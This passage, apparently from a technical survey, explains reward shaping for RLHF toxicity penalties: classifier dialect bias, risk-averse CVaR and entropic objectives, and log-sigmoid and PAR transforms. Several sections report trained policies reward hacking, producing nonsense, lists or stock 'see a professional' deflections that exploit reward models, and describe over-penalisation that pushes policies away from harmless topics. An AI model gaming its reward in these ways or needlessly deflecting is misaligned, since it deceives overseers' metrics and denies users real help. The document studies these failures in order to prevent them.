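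The next table applies a step penalty with $\lambda/\beta=5$ to the English texts that each system flagged. The last two columns, calculated from Sabadin and colleagues' error rates, show how much of its original weight each kind of text would keep on average:

| Classifier | AUC | Harmless text kept | Hateful text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 49% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.73 | 59% | 16% |
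| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 | 74% | 9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.87 | 40% | 1% |

A penalty based on the toxicity classifier would remove half the harmless text and hardly change the ratio of harmless to hateful text. The three guard models would do much better. PolyGuard would remove nearly all the hateful text but also more of the harmless text than the others. Developers could adjust this trade-off by moving the step.

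The texts in this test are short and deliberately difficult, so the classifiers would probably do better on typical model outputs. The guard models were also designed for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems.

The toxicity classifier's typical score for harmless text also varied by language, from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. At the strengths used for the tweets, a growing exponential would leave a harmless text with 99% of its weight at the French score, but only 4% at the Portuguese score. Developers could correct the difference by rescaling the scores separately for each language. This works because the penalty then depends on the text's language as well as its score, but it doesn't improve the ranking of texts within a language.

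### Dialect bias in other rewards

Toxicity penalties are usually combined with another reward, which can have its own biases. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models that score answers according to general human preferences rather than toxicity. When software converted the prompts and answers into African-American English, the models picked the preferred answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 scored answers in mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African-American English.

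The results were mixed for tweets and speech that people had produced themselves, so awkward conversions may explain part of the bias. If the bias is real, a general preference reward could push a policy away from the dialect even when the toxicity penalty does not.

Emotion classifiers make a related error. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that one model falsely detected emotions in 25% of cases when a text had few features of African-American English, and in 60% when it had many. The best models in the study also falsely detected anger and disgust more often in the dialect, and joy less often. An emotion classifier would therefore be a poor choice as a second check on a toxicity classifier's dialect bias.

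### One penalty for every user

A fine-tuned model applies what it learned from one penalty function to all its users, although they disagree about what is offensive. Whether a word is offensive can also depend on who says it. Welbl and colleagues argued that a language model should not use slurs that a minority has reclaimed, because it does not belong to that group, but they accepted that some applications would need a different rule.

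Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tried to adapt a model to individual users without retraining it. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each user $u$ and each of six Perspective categories $j$, such as insults or threats, they calculated a sensitivity

$$s_{u,j}=\frac{\sum_y d_{u,y}\,c_j(y)}{\sum_y d_{u,y}},\qquad d_{u,y}=1-\frac{\text{rating}_{u,y}}{100}$$

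where $c_j(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ in that category. Disliked answers count more, so a user who gives low ratings to insulting answers gets a high sensitivity to insults.

The resulting profiles varied widely because users differed both in taste and in which answers they happened to see. Someone who rated every answer 50 would get a sensitivity equal to the average toxicity of the answers they saw, so two equally indifferent users could have different profiles. The researchers call the profile a proxy.

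One of the seven methods they tested works like a linear penalty with a separate strength for each user and category. As the model writes, the method lowers the chance of each candidate token in proportion to the token's toxicity scores and the user's sensitivities. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this brought the answers' toxicity scores 34% closer to those of each user's highest-rated answers.

The other methods achieved between 28% and 47%. The largest reduction came from adding instructions and examples to the prompt, but that mostly made answers milder for everyone instead of adapting them to each user. Results also differed between demographic groups, and in one case the intervention moved the scores further from the users' preferred answers. No users rated the new answers, and Perspective supplied both the profiles and the test scores, so its errors about dialect and identity also affect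 these results.

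## Penalties aimed at the rare worst outputs: risk-averse fine-tuning

Two models can have the same average toxicity score and pose very different risks. Suppose every answer from one model scores 0.1, while one in nine answers from another scores 0.9 and the rest score 0. Both average 0.1, but only the second model produces highly toxic answers.

The table shows the average penalty for each model, with $k=5$. The exponential rows omit the constants that scale those penalties to a maximum of 1, because the constants don't affect which model has the higher average penalty.

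| Penalty | Always 0.1 | 0.9 once in nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $c$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Step at 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Logarithmic, $-\ln(1-c)$ | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Saturating exponential, $1-e^{-kc}$ | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Growing exponential, $e^{kc}$ | 1.65 | 10.9 |

A linear penalty treats one very toxic answer the same as nine mild ones with the same total toxicity score. A growing exponential gets steeper as the score rises, so it penalizes the one very toxic answer more heavily. A saturating exponential does the opposite, so a policy could lower its average penalty by replacing constant mild rudeness with occasional severe abuse.

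### Entropic risk

Minimising the average of a growing exponential amounts to minimising a quantity called entropic risk:

$$\rho_k(c)=\frac{1}{k}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{kc}\big]$$

The logarithm always rises with its input, so the policy with the lowest average exponential also has the lowest entropic risk. (This holds when toxicity is the only concern. If the reward also includes helpfulness, the logarithm changes how the two trade off.)

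*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains entropic risk in economic terms, as the guaranteed amount of money that a person values as much as a gamble. For toxicity, it is the constant score that would be as bad as the model's actual mix of scores. The first model's entropic risk is 0.1, and the second's is 0.48.

For small $k$, $e^{kc}$ is close to $1+kc+k^2c^2/2$. Averaging this and using $\ln(1+u)\approx u-u^2/2$ gives

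$$\rho_k(c)\approx\mathbb{E}[c]+\frac{k}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

Entropic risk is therefore roughly the mean plus $k/2$ times the variance. The second model's scores have a variance of 0.08, so with $k=1$ the approximation gives 0.14, close to the exact value of 0.15. With $k=5$ it gives 0.30 instead of 0.48, because the terms it leaves out are large.

The saturating exponential corresponds to a negative $k$, which subtracts the variance instead of adding it. Economists call this preference for variance risk-seeking. Under this penalty, the second model counts as no worse than one that always scores 0.02.

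### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The second model's CVaR is 0.9 when $\alpha$ is one ninth, 0.5 when $\alpha$ is one fifth, and 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 1, which includes every answer. The first model's CVaR is 0.1 for every $\alpha$.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for CVaR that makes it easier to compare with the penalty functions. Written for toxicity scores, it is

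$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The term inside the average is a penalty that is zero up to a threshold $\eta$ and then rises linearly. The best value of $\eta$ is the score at which the worst fraction begins, so the threshold moves as the policy changes. A score of 0.3 may be well below the threshold early in training, but among the worst fifth once most of the abuse is gone. A growing exponential penalizes a score of 0.3 by the same amount throughout training.

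The two measures also treat severity differently. If the worst fifth of one model's answers all score 0.75, and the worst fifth of another's are half 0.5 and half 1, the two models have the same CVaR at that level. Entropic risk is higher for the second model if the other answers are the same. Doubling every score doubles CVaR but more than doubles entropic risk if the scores vary, so a value of $k$ that works for probabilities may be far too harsh for logits.

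### Training on the worst texts

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, adapted PPO to focus on CVaR. They called the method RA-RLHF. For one of their toxicity tasks, continuing Wikipedia comments, it worked as follows:

1. The policy starts as a model already fine-tuned on non-toxic text, so that it produces some good continuations from the beginning.
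2. In each of 288 iterations, the policy continues 128 prompts and the toxicity classifier scores the results.
3. For the first 30 iterations, PPO trains on all 128 texts.
4. After that, the algorithm drops the least toxic texts from each batch, and the number it drops rises steadily.
5. From 95% of the way through training, PPO uses only the worst 20%, or 26 texts per batch.

On this schedule, the full selection applies only to about the last 15 iterations. Over the whole run, the algorithm discards nearly two fifths of the texts it generates.

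Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) introduced the gradual start in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* to address a problem they called blindness to success. In one of their tests, an agent had to cross a maze. The shortest path led past a spot where a guard sometimes demanded a heavy payment, and a longer path avoided it. The longer path had the better CVaR, but a standard algorithm that trained only on the worst 5% of attempts never learned to take it. Those attempts had either met the guard or failed to reach the goal, so the successful ones were left out of training. Similarly, a policy trained only on its most toxic continuations may get few examples of a good response to a provocative prompt.

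RA-RLHF only approximates CVaR. The exact method makes every selected text less likely, except those right at the threshold. Chaudhary and colleagues instead pass the selected texts to ordinary PPO, which rescales the advantages so that they average zero. As a result, the less toxic texts among the worst 26 can become more likely.

### Results on toxic prompts

The team trained the smallest GPT-2 on the Wikipedia comments and on RealToxicityPrompts, with 30% toxic prompts in training and 50% in testing. The reward came from toxic-bert, a publicly available toxicity classifier. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), a later copy of the paper, gives the average rewards for the worst test prompts. Higher values mean less toxic continuations:

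| Model | Wikipedia comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| RA-RLHF | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The values for ordinary PPO and RA-RLHF are averages of three runs, and the two methods differ by several times the variation between runs. Two other baselines, DExperts and an instruction to write non-toxic text, made little difference. Quark used GPT-2 Large, which has over six times as many parameters, so its scores are not directly comparable.

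In one published example, the prompt ended with "a stupid, unthinking". The PPO model continued with a rant about a "hateful, and racist website", while the RA-RLHF model continued with "decision. Be accountable and fix it."

These rewards exceed 1, so they are probably the classifier's toxicity logits with the sign reversed. If so, the improvement from 2.56 to 2.83 means the toxicity score fell from about 0.07 to 0.06.

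The results provide less evidence about rare outputs than the method's purpose suggests, because the team defined the tail by prompts rather than outputs. The tail included every prompt with a reward of up to 5, which corresponds to a toxicity score of 0.7% or more. Half the test prompts were toxic, so the tail probably covered at least half the test set. The team then averaged the rewards of all the continuations, so a few severe outputs could easily go unnoticed.

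A separate table compares one run of each method on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model | Average reward, all prompts | Average reward, worst prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.58 | 1.62 | 174 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 3.15 | 1.21 | 123 |
| Ordinary PPO | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147 |
| RA-RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155 |

Risk aversion usually means accepting a worse average in exchange for better results in the worst cases. RA-RLHF did better than PPO on both, by 0.29 on average and 0.39 on the worst prompts. This suggests part of its gain came from training the policy harder against toxicity in general.

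RA-RLHF's perplexity on a fixed set of non-toxic human text was about 5% higher than PPO's, which fits that explanation. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence from the reference model would show how much of the gain comes from focusing on the worst texts.

The team tested different settings only on a film-review task, which rewarded positive sentiment. Training on the worst 20% of texts instead of the worst 40% raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Starting to drop texts almost immediately, instead of after 30 iterations, made little difference. Blindness to success may therefore be a smaller problem for this kind of task than for mazes, although the team still dropped the texts gradually.

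### Retraining at five risk levels

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence about the worst outputs. They trained Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, with RA-RLHF at five values of $\alpha$, and measured the CVaR of its continuations of RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives average toxicity scores from toxic-bert over five random seeds:

| Training | Worst 20% of outputs | Worst 80% of outputs |
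|---|---|---|
| None | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| $\alpha=0.7$ | 0.238 | 0.084 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.174 | 0.083 |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.105 | 0.086 |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.1 reduced the toxicity of the worst fifth by almost two thirds but barely changed the broader average in the last column.

The researchers also developed a policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can adjust its caution without retraining. At $\alpha=0.2$ it scored 0.105 on the worst fifth, compared with 0.104 for an RA-RLHF model trained at that $\alpha$. A version of their method trained at a single $\alpha$ outperformed RA-RLHF in most cases. This may be because it learns the threshold $\eta$ with a small network instead of sorting each batch and discarding part of it.

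The same classifier supplied both the reward and these scores, so the researchers also had Gemma 4, a much larger Google model, judge the outputs' safety. On RealToxicityPrompts, it almost never preferred the untrained model to theirs, while the RA-RLHF models won about half of their comparisons. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting the classifier. However, a safety judge could also favor bland or meaningless text, and no people rated the outputs.

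In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the policy's whole distribution of harm with the reference model's. They rank each model's answers from least to most harmful, compare the two rankings position by position, and add up the gaps wherever the policy's answer is less harmful. This sum must stay above a minimum. Their score covers harmful answers in general. They report that answers were less harmful than with a limit on average harm, and that helpfulness was competitive.

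The basic version of this sum ignores positions where the policy has become worse, so it can give a change and its reverse the same score. In the two-model example, changing from the first model to the second improves eight ninths of the answers by 0.1, and changing back improves one ninth by 0.8. Both total 0.089. The researchers offer a version that gives more weight to the most harmful answers, which would favour the first model.

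### Few samples and noisy updates

Greenberg and colleagues point out that an algorithm that learns from only a fraction $\alpha$ of its samples needs about $1/\alpha$ times as many samples. At $\alpha=0.05$, a batch of 128 texts leaves only seven to learn from. Liu and colleagues' bound on the squared error of their updates grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the smallest $\alpha$ roughly quadruples the bound.

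Greenberg and colleagues generated more of the risky situations, then corrected for the oversampling. With language models, developers can use more provocative prompts, as Hugging Face did in its detoxification experiment. Without the correction, though, this trains the policy for a more hostile set of users than it will have.

Entropic risk uses every sample, but a few can dominate the average. In the second model, one answer in nine accounts for 92% of the average of $e^{5c}$. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, report that the updates in existing policy-gradient methods for entropic risk are noisy and numerically unstable. They developed a more stable method and tested it on simulated robots.

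*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) finds that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a task, whereas CVaR can avoid this. That result probably overstates the difficulty for toxicity penalties, because the classifier usually scores a text only once, at the end, and its score is a probability, which can't exceed 1. With $k=5$, $e^{kc}$ is therefore at most about 148, however long the text.

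Selecting the worst texts also doesn't help when a batch contains no abuse. If one continuation in 1,000 is abusive, only about one in eight batches of 128 will contain any. In the other seven, RA-RLHF still selects the worst 20%, and all of those texts are harmless.

### When the worst texts are harmless

The highest-scoring texts also include the classifier's false positives, such as the description of a beer that Perspective scored at 0.90. Focusing on the tail gives these texts more influence over training.

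Suppose a policy writes 1,000 continuations, of which 50 are abusive and 20 are harmless but get equally high toxicity scores. If training selects the worst-scoring 5%, about 36 of the 50 selected texts will be abusive. Suppose training then removes 45 of the abusive texts without affecting the harmless ones. The worst 5% will now contain the 5 remaining abusive texts, the 20 high-scoring harmless texts and 25 ordinary texts, so 90% will be harmless. Further training could mostly teach the policy to avoid harmless subjects.

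An exponentially growing penalty avoids part of this problem. It would still penalise the false alarms heavily, but it would barely penalise the ordinary texts, because their scores are low. A developer who prefers CVaR could stop selecting texts below a fixed toxicity score.

None of these experiments measured how many of the selected texts were false alarms. Liu and colleagues also note that no field using CVaR has an accepted rule for choosing $\alpha$. For toxicity, developers could raise $\alpha$ or stop training once human readers find most of the selected texts harmless.

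## Capping the reward: log-sigmoid and sigmoid transforms

Risk-averse methods concentrate on a policy's worst answers. Training can also go wrong on the best ones, because many rewards keep rising after an answer is good enough, and the highest scores are often the least reliable. Two research groups tried to prevent these problems by flattening the reward for high-scoring answers. Their reward models, which learn from human comparisons to give better answers higher scores, mostly scored helpfulness or general quality, though one scored harmlessness. Neither group penalised toxicity specifically, so the conclusions here about toxicity penalties are inferences.

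### From human comparisons to a log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, began with how a reward model learns. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. The usual statistical model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the difference between the answers' scores determines the odds:

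$$\Pr(y\text{ beats }y')=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

To give the scores a meaning, the researchers choose a reference answer for each prompt and call another answer good if an annotator would prefer it. If the reference answer scores $b(x)$, the baseline, an answer is good with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-b(x))$. They want the policy to write what the reference model would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, and with an exponent to control the strength, this policy is

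$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;\sigma\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)^{1/\beta}$$

For any reward $u$, the training objective leads to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}$, rescaled to one. The two expressions agree if

$$u(x,y)=\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)$$

The log-sigmoid transform caps the reward at 0 but sets no lower limit. An answer 6 points above the baseline gets −0.002, one at the baseline gets −0.69, and one 6 points below gets −6.002. Well below the baseline, the reward falls almost one for one with the raw score.

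A toxicity classifier is trained on labels for single texts rather than on comparisons between texts, so its logit already has a meaningful zero and needs no baseline. Wang and colleagues also derive this simpler case, in which the transform is equivalent to subtracting the logarithmic penalty.

The ceiling changes how strongly training favors an answer that beats the reference 99.9% of the time over one that beats it 99% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, training on the raw score multiplies the probability of the better answer relative to the other by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01. Human readers would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

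### When helpfulness pays for harm

Developers who want answers to be both helpful and harmless often add the two rewards. Suppose a user wants a note to a neighbour who keeps parking in her space. One draft is very persuasive but calls the neighbour a parasite. Another is polite and adequate, and a third answer refuses to get involved. The table gives invented scores relative to the baselines:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum of log-sigmoids | Probability of being good on both |
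|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting note | 5 | −2 | 3 | −2.13 | 12% |
| Polite note | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.63 | 53% |
| Refusal | −4 | 7 | 3 | −4.02 | 2% |

Under plain addition with $\beta=1$, the insulting note and the refusal both become 2.7 times as likely relative to the polite one, because the insulting note's helpfulness offsets its harm and the refusal's harmlessness offsets its uselessness. With log-sigmoids, the polite note becomes 4.5 times as likely relative to the insulting one and about 30 times as likely relative to the refusal. Making the insulting note more persuasive would barely help it, because its harmlessness term alone is −2.13 and its helpfulness term can never rise above zero.

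The last column follows from the one before it, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good on both counts. Independence fails when two rewards measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a developer adds log-sigmoids for toxicity and for insults, and a remark has a 50% chance of passing each test. If it always passes or fails both together, its true chance of passing both is 50%, but the sum implies 25%, so the policy is penalized twice for one possible insult.

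Trade-offs also return when an answer scores far below both baselines, because both terms are then almost linear. An improvement in one can make up for an equal loss in the other, as with plain addition.

The function that Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied to harmlessness alone would give the insulting note a total of $2\times(-2)+5=1$ and the polite note $\ln 2+1=1.69$. The polite note scores higher, but one more point of helpfulness would put the insulting note ahead again. They chose the function's settings by searching a small grid for the best average of the helpfulness and harmlessness win rates, which does not rule out individual answers in which helpfulness outweighs an insult.

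Other systems have had the same problem with summed rewards. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a tool-using model earned points for grounding its answers in tool results even when the answers were wrong, and it learned to exploit this. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, multiplied its rewards so that a good final answer could not compensate for poor reasoning. A product of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot fall below zero, whereas a sum of log-sigmoids keeps falling as either quality gets worse.

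### Testing the log-sigmoid on a chat model

Wang and colleagues used two sets of human comparisons from Anthropic, 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained their reward models, each with 220 million parameters, on half of each set and kept the other half for reinforcement learning. The policy was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred answers from the helpfulness data. They then trained the policy with PPO for 20,000 steps at several KL coefficients.

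The harmlessness baseline was the scores of replies such as "I can't answer that". Such replies would be a poor standard for helpfulness, so the helpfulness baseline was the score that only the best 15% of the starting model's answers exceeded. This was estimated from 64 sampled answers to each prompt.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the results with two other models, a much larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and a bigger PaLM 2 instructed to compare answers. They published the win rates only as graphs. The log-sigmoid outperformed the raw reward with both evaluators, at every level of divergence from the starting model. Its policies also produced fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with suspiciously high ones.

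Policies trained on the raw rewards learned shortcuts. Those trained for helpfulness wrote more of their answers as lists. Those trained for harmlessness increasingly told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, and began to give similar answers to different questions as their divergence grew. Both habits were much less common with the log-sigmoid. The advice to see a professional is relevant to over-penalisation because it earns a high harmlessness score without answering the question.

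For the combined test, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median score on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of log-sigmoids did better on this test than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards, which gave 60% of the weight to helpfulness.

They repeated the comparison with best-of-$k$ sampling, which generates up to 191 answers and returns the one with the highest combined reward. This involves no training, so the policy has little opportunity to exploit the reward models, but the log-sigmoids still did better. This suggests that part of their advantage comes from how they combine the two goals. In PPO runs with high divergence, the gap was much larger. Policies trained with the weighted sum optimized for extreme harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness model to make up for what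 they had lost.

These results provide little evidence about provocative prompts, because the combined training used prompts only from the helpfulness data. The larger reward model may also share errors with the smaller ones, since all of them were trained on the same comparisons.

The KL coefficients help explain why very bad answers became rarer. The researchers had to use smaller coefficients with the log-sigmoid to reach a similar divergence, because good answers no longer pulled the policy away from the reference model. For harmlessness, the smallest coefficient was 0.033 with the log-sigmoid and 0.20 with the raw reward. Both rewards have the same slope far below the baseline, so at these settings the log-sigmoid penalises the worst answers about six times as heavily relative to the KL term. Capping the reward for good answers therefore lets developers penalise bad ones more heavily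 at the same divergence.

Wang and colleagues also tested the baseline and the log-sigmoid separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the baseline alone made no difference, as theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid alone, with a baseline of zero for every prompt, did worse than using the raw reward. A score of zero can be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, so the reward flattened too early for some prompts and too late for others.

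### Preference as Reward

Jiayi Fu, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues use the same probability without the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), appears in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they first published in 2025 and revised in January 2026. For each prompt, the reference model writes $M$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_M$, and the policy's answer earns

$$R_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_m)\big)$$

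The sigmoid of the difference in reward between the policy's answer and the reference model's answer is the reward model's estimate, always between 0 and 1, of how often people would prefer the policy's answer. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the differences are close to zero at first, where the sigmoid is steepest.

PAR follows two principles. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The second principle comes from the observation that policies can learn fairly safely from low-scoring answers but tend to exploit the reward model at high scores. In the paper's tests, the reward model's estimated preferences closely matched a judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, or a lead of 1.4 points over the reference answer. Above that, the win rate given by the judge dropped while the estimates kept rising.

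The argument for limits concerns PPO's critic. The critic learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions, so rewards that vary widely are hard for it to fit. Poor predictions lead to erratic advantages, and these can push the policy too far in a single update. The researchers prove that if the reward at every token stays between −1 and 1, the variance of the total return is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

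where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. This limit is too loose to explain much. At $\gamma=0.999$ it is a million, and without discounting there is no limit at all. A simpler calculation supports the argument better. The reward model scores only the finished answer, so if the KL charges are small, the return stays close to the range from 0 to 1 and its variance can't be much above ¼. Raw scores between −5 and 10 could have a variance of 56.

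A second theorem assumes that a person answers yes or no at random, with probability $\sigma$ of yes, and shows that using $\sigma$ as the reward makes updates less noisy than using the person's answer. It covers only rewards whose average equals $\sigma$, so it can't show that a sigmoid is better than a log-sigmoid, a raw score or another bounded curve.

### Ceilings, curves and baselines

The researchers tested these ideas on Google's Gemma 2 2B, mainly with about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences. The reward model matched the preference labels about 70% of the time on test data, so the policy had many errors to exploit.

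Policies trained without shaping did exploit them. When a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, one policy wrote of "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Runs tended to fail this way once the average raw score passed about 6. Capping scores at 5 reduced the problem, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

The researchers then compared several S-shaped curves. Both the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) worked better when the researchers first subtracted the scores of reference answers. The two curves should behave similarly, since $\tanh(u)=2\sigma(2u)-1$ is a sigmoid with twice the height and a steeper middle. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, but using none was much worse.

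The curve $\sigma(3(u-3))$, where $u$ is the response's reward minus the reference answer's reward, is also bounded, but it rises sharply only around $u = 3$. At the start of training, when $u$ is near 0, its slope is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR. The policy trained with this curve learned more slowly at first and later exploited the reward model, so an upper limit alone was not enough to prevent exploitation.

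The next table compares PAR with other transformations of the same reward. In the formulas, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores. The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general user requests. DeepSeek-V3 is the judge, and the win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The best checkpoint is the saved version of each policy with the highest win rate on separate test prompts.

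| Reward | Formula | Win rate, best checkpoint | Win rate, end of epoch | Answer length, end of epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | $r$ | 70.5% | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 69.9% | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped | $r$, limited to $\mu\pm s$ | 70.6% | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\ln\sigma(r-b)$ | 72.2% | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 69.0% | 67.0% | 1,159 |
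| PAR | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, averaged | 69.4% | 70.8% | 1,207 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the unshaped, standardised and clipped rewards had ruined the policy, while PAR and min-max had kept it close to its best. According to the paper's summary, PAR beats every competitor by at least 5 percentage points, but its lead over min-max in the table is only 3.8 points. The difference was clearer over two epochs, when the min-max policy's win rate fell and PAR's held up.

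PAR's best checkpoint was about as good as those of the alternatives, but PAR gave developers more time to stop training before the policy got worse. That can be valuable when they have no reliable test for when to stop. The researchers acknowledge that reward hacking is unavoidable if training continues long enough.

The KL coefficient in these runs, 0.005, helps explain why PAR only delays the problem. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the probability of an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time, relative to one that beats it 98% of the time, by $e^{0.01/0.005}$, or about 7.4. Flattening the reward weakens the incentive to chase high scores, but the incentive remains strong when the KL coefficient is this small.

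Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the highest reward an answer could earn rose as the policy's scores went up. Once scores reach a fixed ceiling, further increases earn no extra reward. The critic's difficulties less easily explain the failure of standardised rewards, which have a standard deviation of about 1 by construction. But standardised rewards have no upper limit, and the same answer earns a different reward as the running mean changes, which could also make the critic's task harder.

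The poor final result for the log-sigmoid seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that it reduced reward hacking. Different KL coefficients may explain this. The smallest one they used for helpfulness with a log-sigmoid was about 0.02, four times the coefficient in the PAR experiments. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the models and reward scales differed. Still, a log-sigmoid leaves some reward for improvements above the baseline, and a weaker KL penalty makes it easier for the policy to optimize for them.

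### A smaller effect under GRPO

Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, min-max and standardised rewards give the same advantages as raw scores, provided the limits or running averages stay fixed within the group. The researchers confirmed that training was almost the same with all three. PAR is nonlinear, so it can change the advantages, but it gave only slightly better results than the raw score later in training.

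None of the GRPO runs showed reward hacking. The win rate fell a little towards the end, but the reward model's scores fell with it, so the reward still reflected the quality of the answers. The researchers attribute the absence of hacking to GRPO's lack of a critic. The comparison with PPO partly supports this explanation, because standardised rewards worked in GRPO but failed in PPO, which has a critic. However, the two algorithms also differ in other ways, including how they group answers and calculate the KL penalty. A sigmoid will probably help less with GRPO than the PPO table suggests.

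### Which end of a toxicity scale to cap

With a toxicity classifier, the most harmless texts get the highest rewards, so capping the reward removes the incentive to make acceptable text look ever more harmless to the classifier. A log-sigmoid levels off only at this upper end, while a sigmoid also levels off among the most toxic texts. In its conference listing, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* calls only for an upper bound, which both curves have. The 2026 version calls more generally for a bounded reward.

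The extra floor can cause over-penalisation if the baseline is in the wrong place. Take the prompt "My new neighbour is" again, and suppose that a plain continuation scores 0.01, a harmless mention of a gay neighbour 0.3 and abuse 0.9. For each reward, a developer adjusts the strength until abuse keeps 1.1% of its original odds relative to the plain continuation. The table shows how much of its original odds the harmless mention keeps:

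| Toxicity score at the baseline | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.4% |

A raw logit would leave 8%. With the baseline at 0.5, the log-sigmoid is the logarithmic penalty and the sigmoid is the linear one.

PAR takes its baseline from the reference model's answers, most of which are harmless, so on an ordinary prompt the baseline would be near 0.01. The harmless mention and the abuse would then both be on the flat lower part of the sigmoid, and the policy would avoid them almost equally. A steep start followed by a plateau suits a general quality score, where most answers are mediocre at first and have room to improve. But a policy whose answers are already mostly harmless starts near the best possible toxicity score, so a steep slope there would mainly magnify small differences between harmless texts. For a toxicity penalty, a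 fixed baseline near the point where text becomes unacceptable seems safer.

Hugging Face's finding that raw logits converged most smoothly does not necessarily conflict with these results. The team judged how well training converged, while PAR's advantage appeared late in training, after other policies had passed their peak. At the best checkpoints, unshaped rewards did as well as PAR. A raw logit could therefore work well in a short run but let the policy get worse in a longer one.

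The probability reward in that comparison was also a sigmoid, but it was not centred, so it was nearly flat for the harmless text that the policy mostly wrote. Subtracting the score of a similar reference answer would make the slope about 1,700 times steeper for the sentence "I do not hate you" from the DeepLearning.AI forum. The probability reward converged poorly, as Fu, Zhao and colleagues would expect of an uncentred sigmoid.

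Raw logits may also have a narrower range than general preference scores. All three sentences from the forum had neutral logits below 5. If the logits rarely go much higher, a policy can gain little reward by exploiting the classifier. In the PAR experiments, by contrast, the average score of the policy trained without shaping rose past 6 as its answers got worse.

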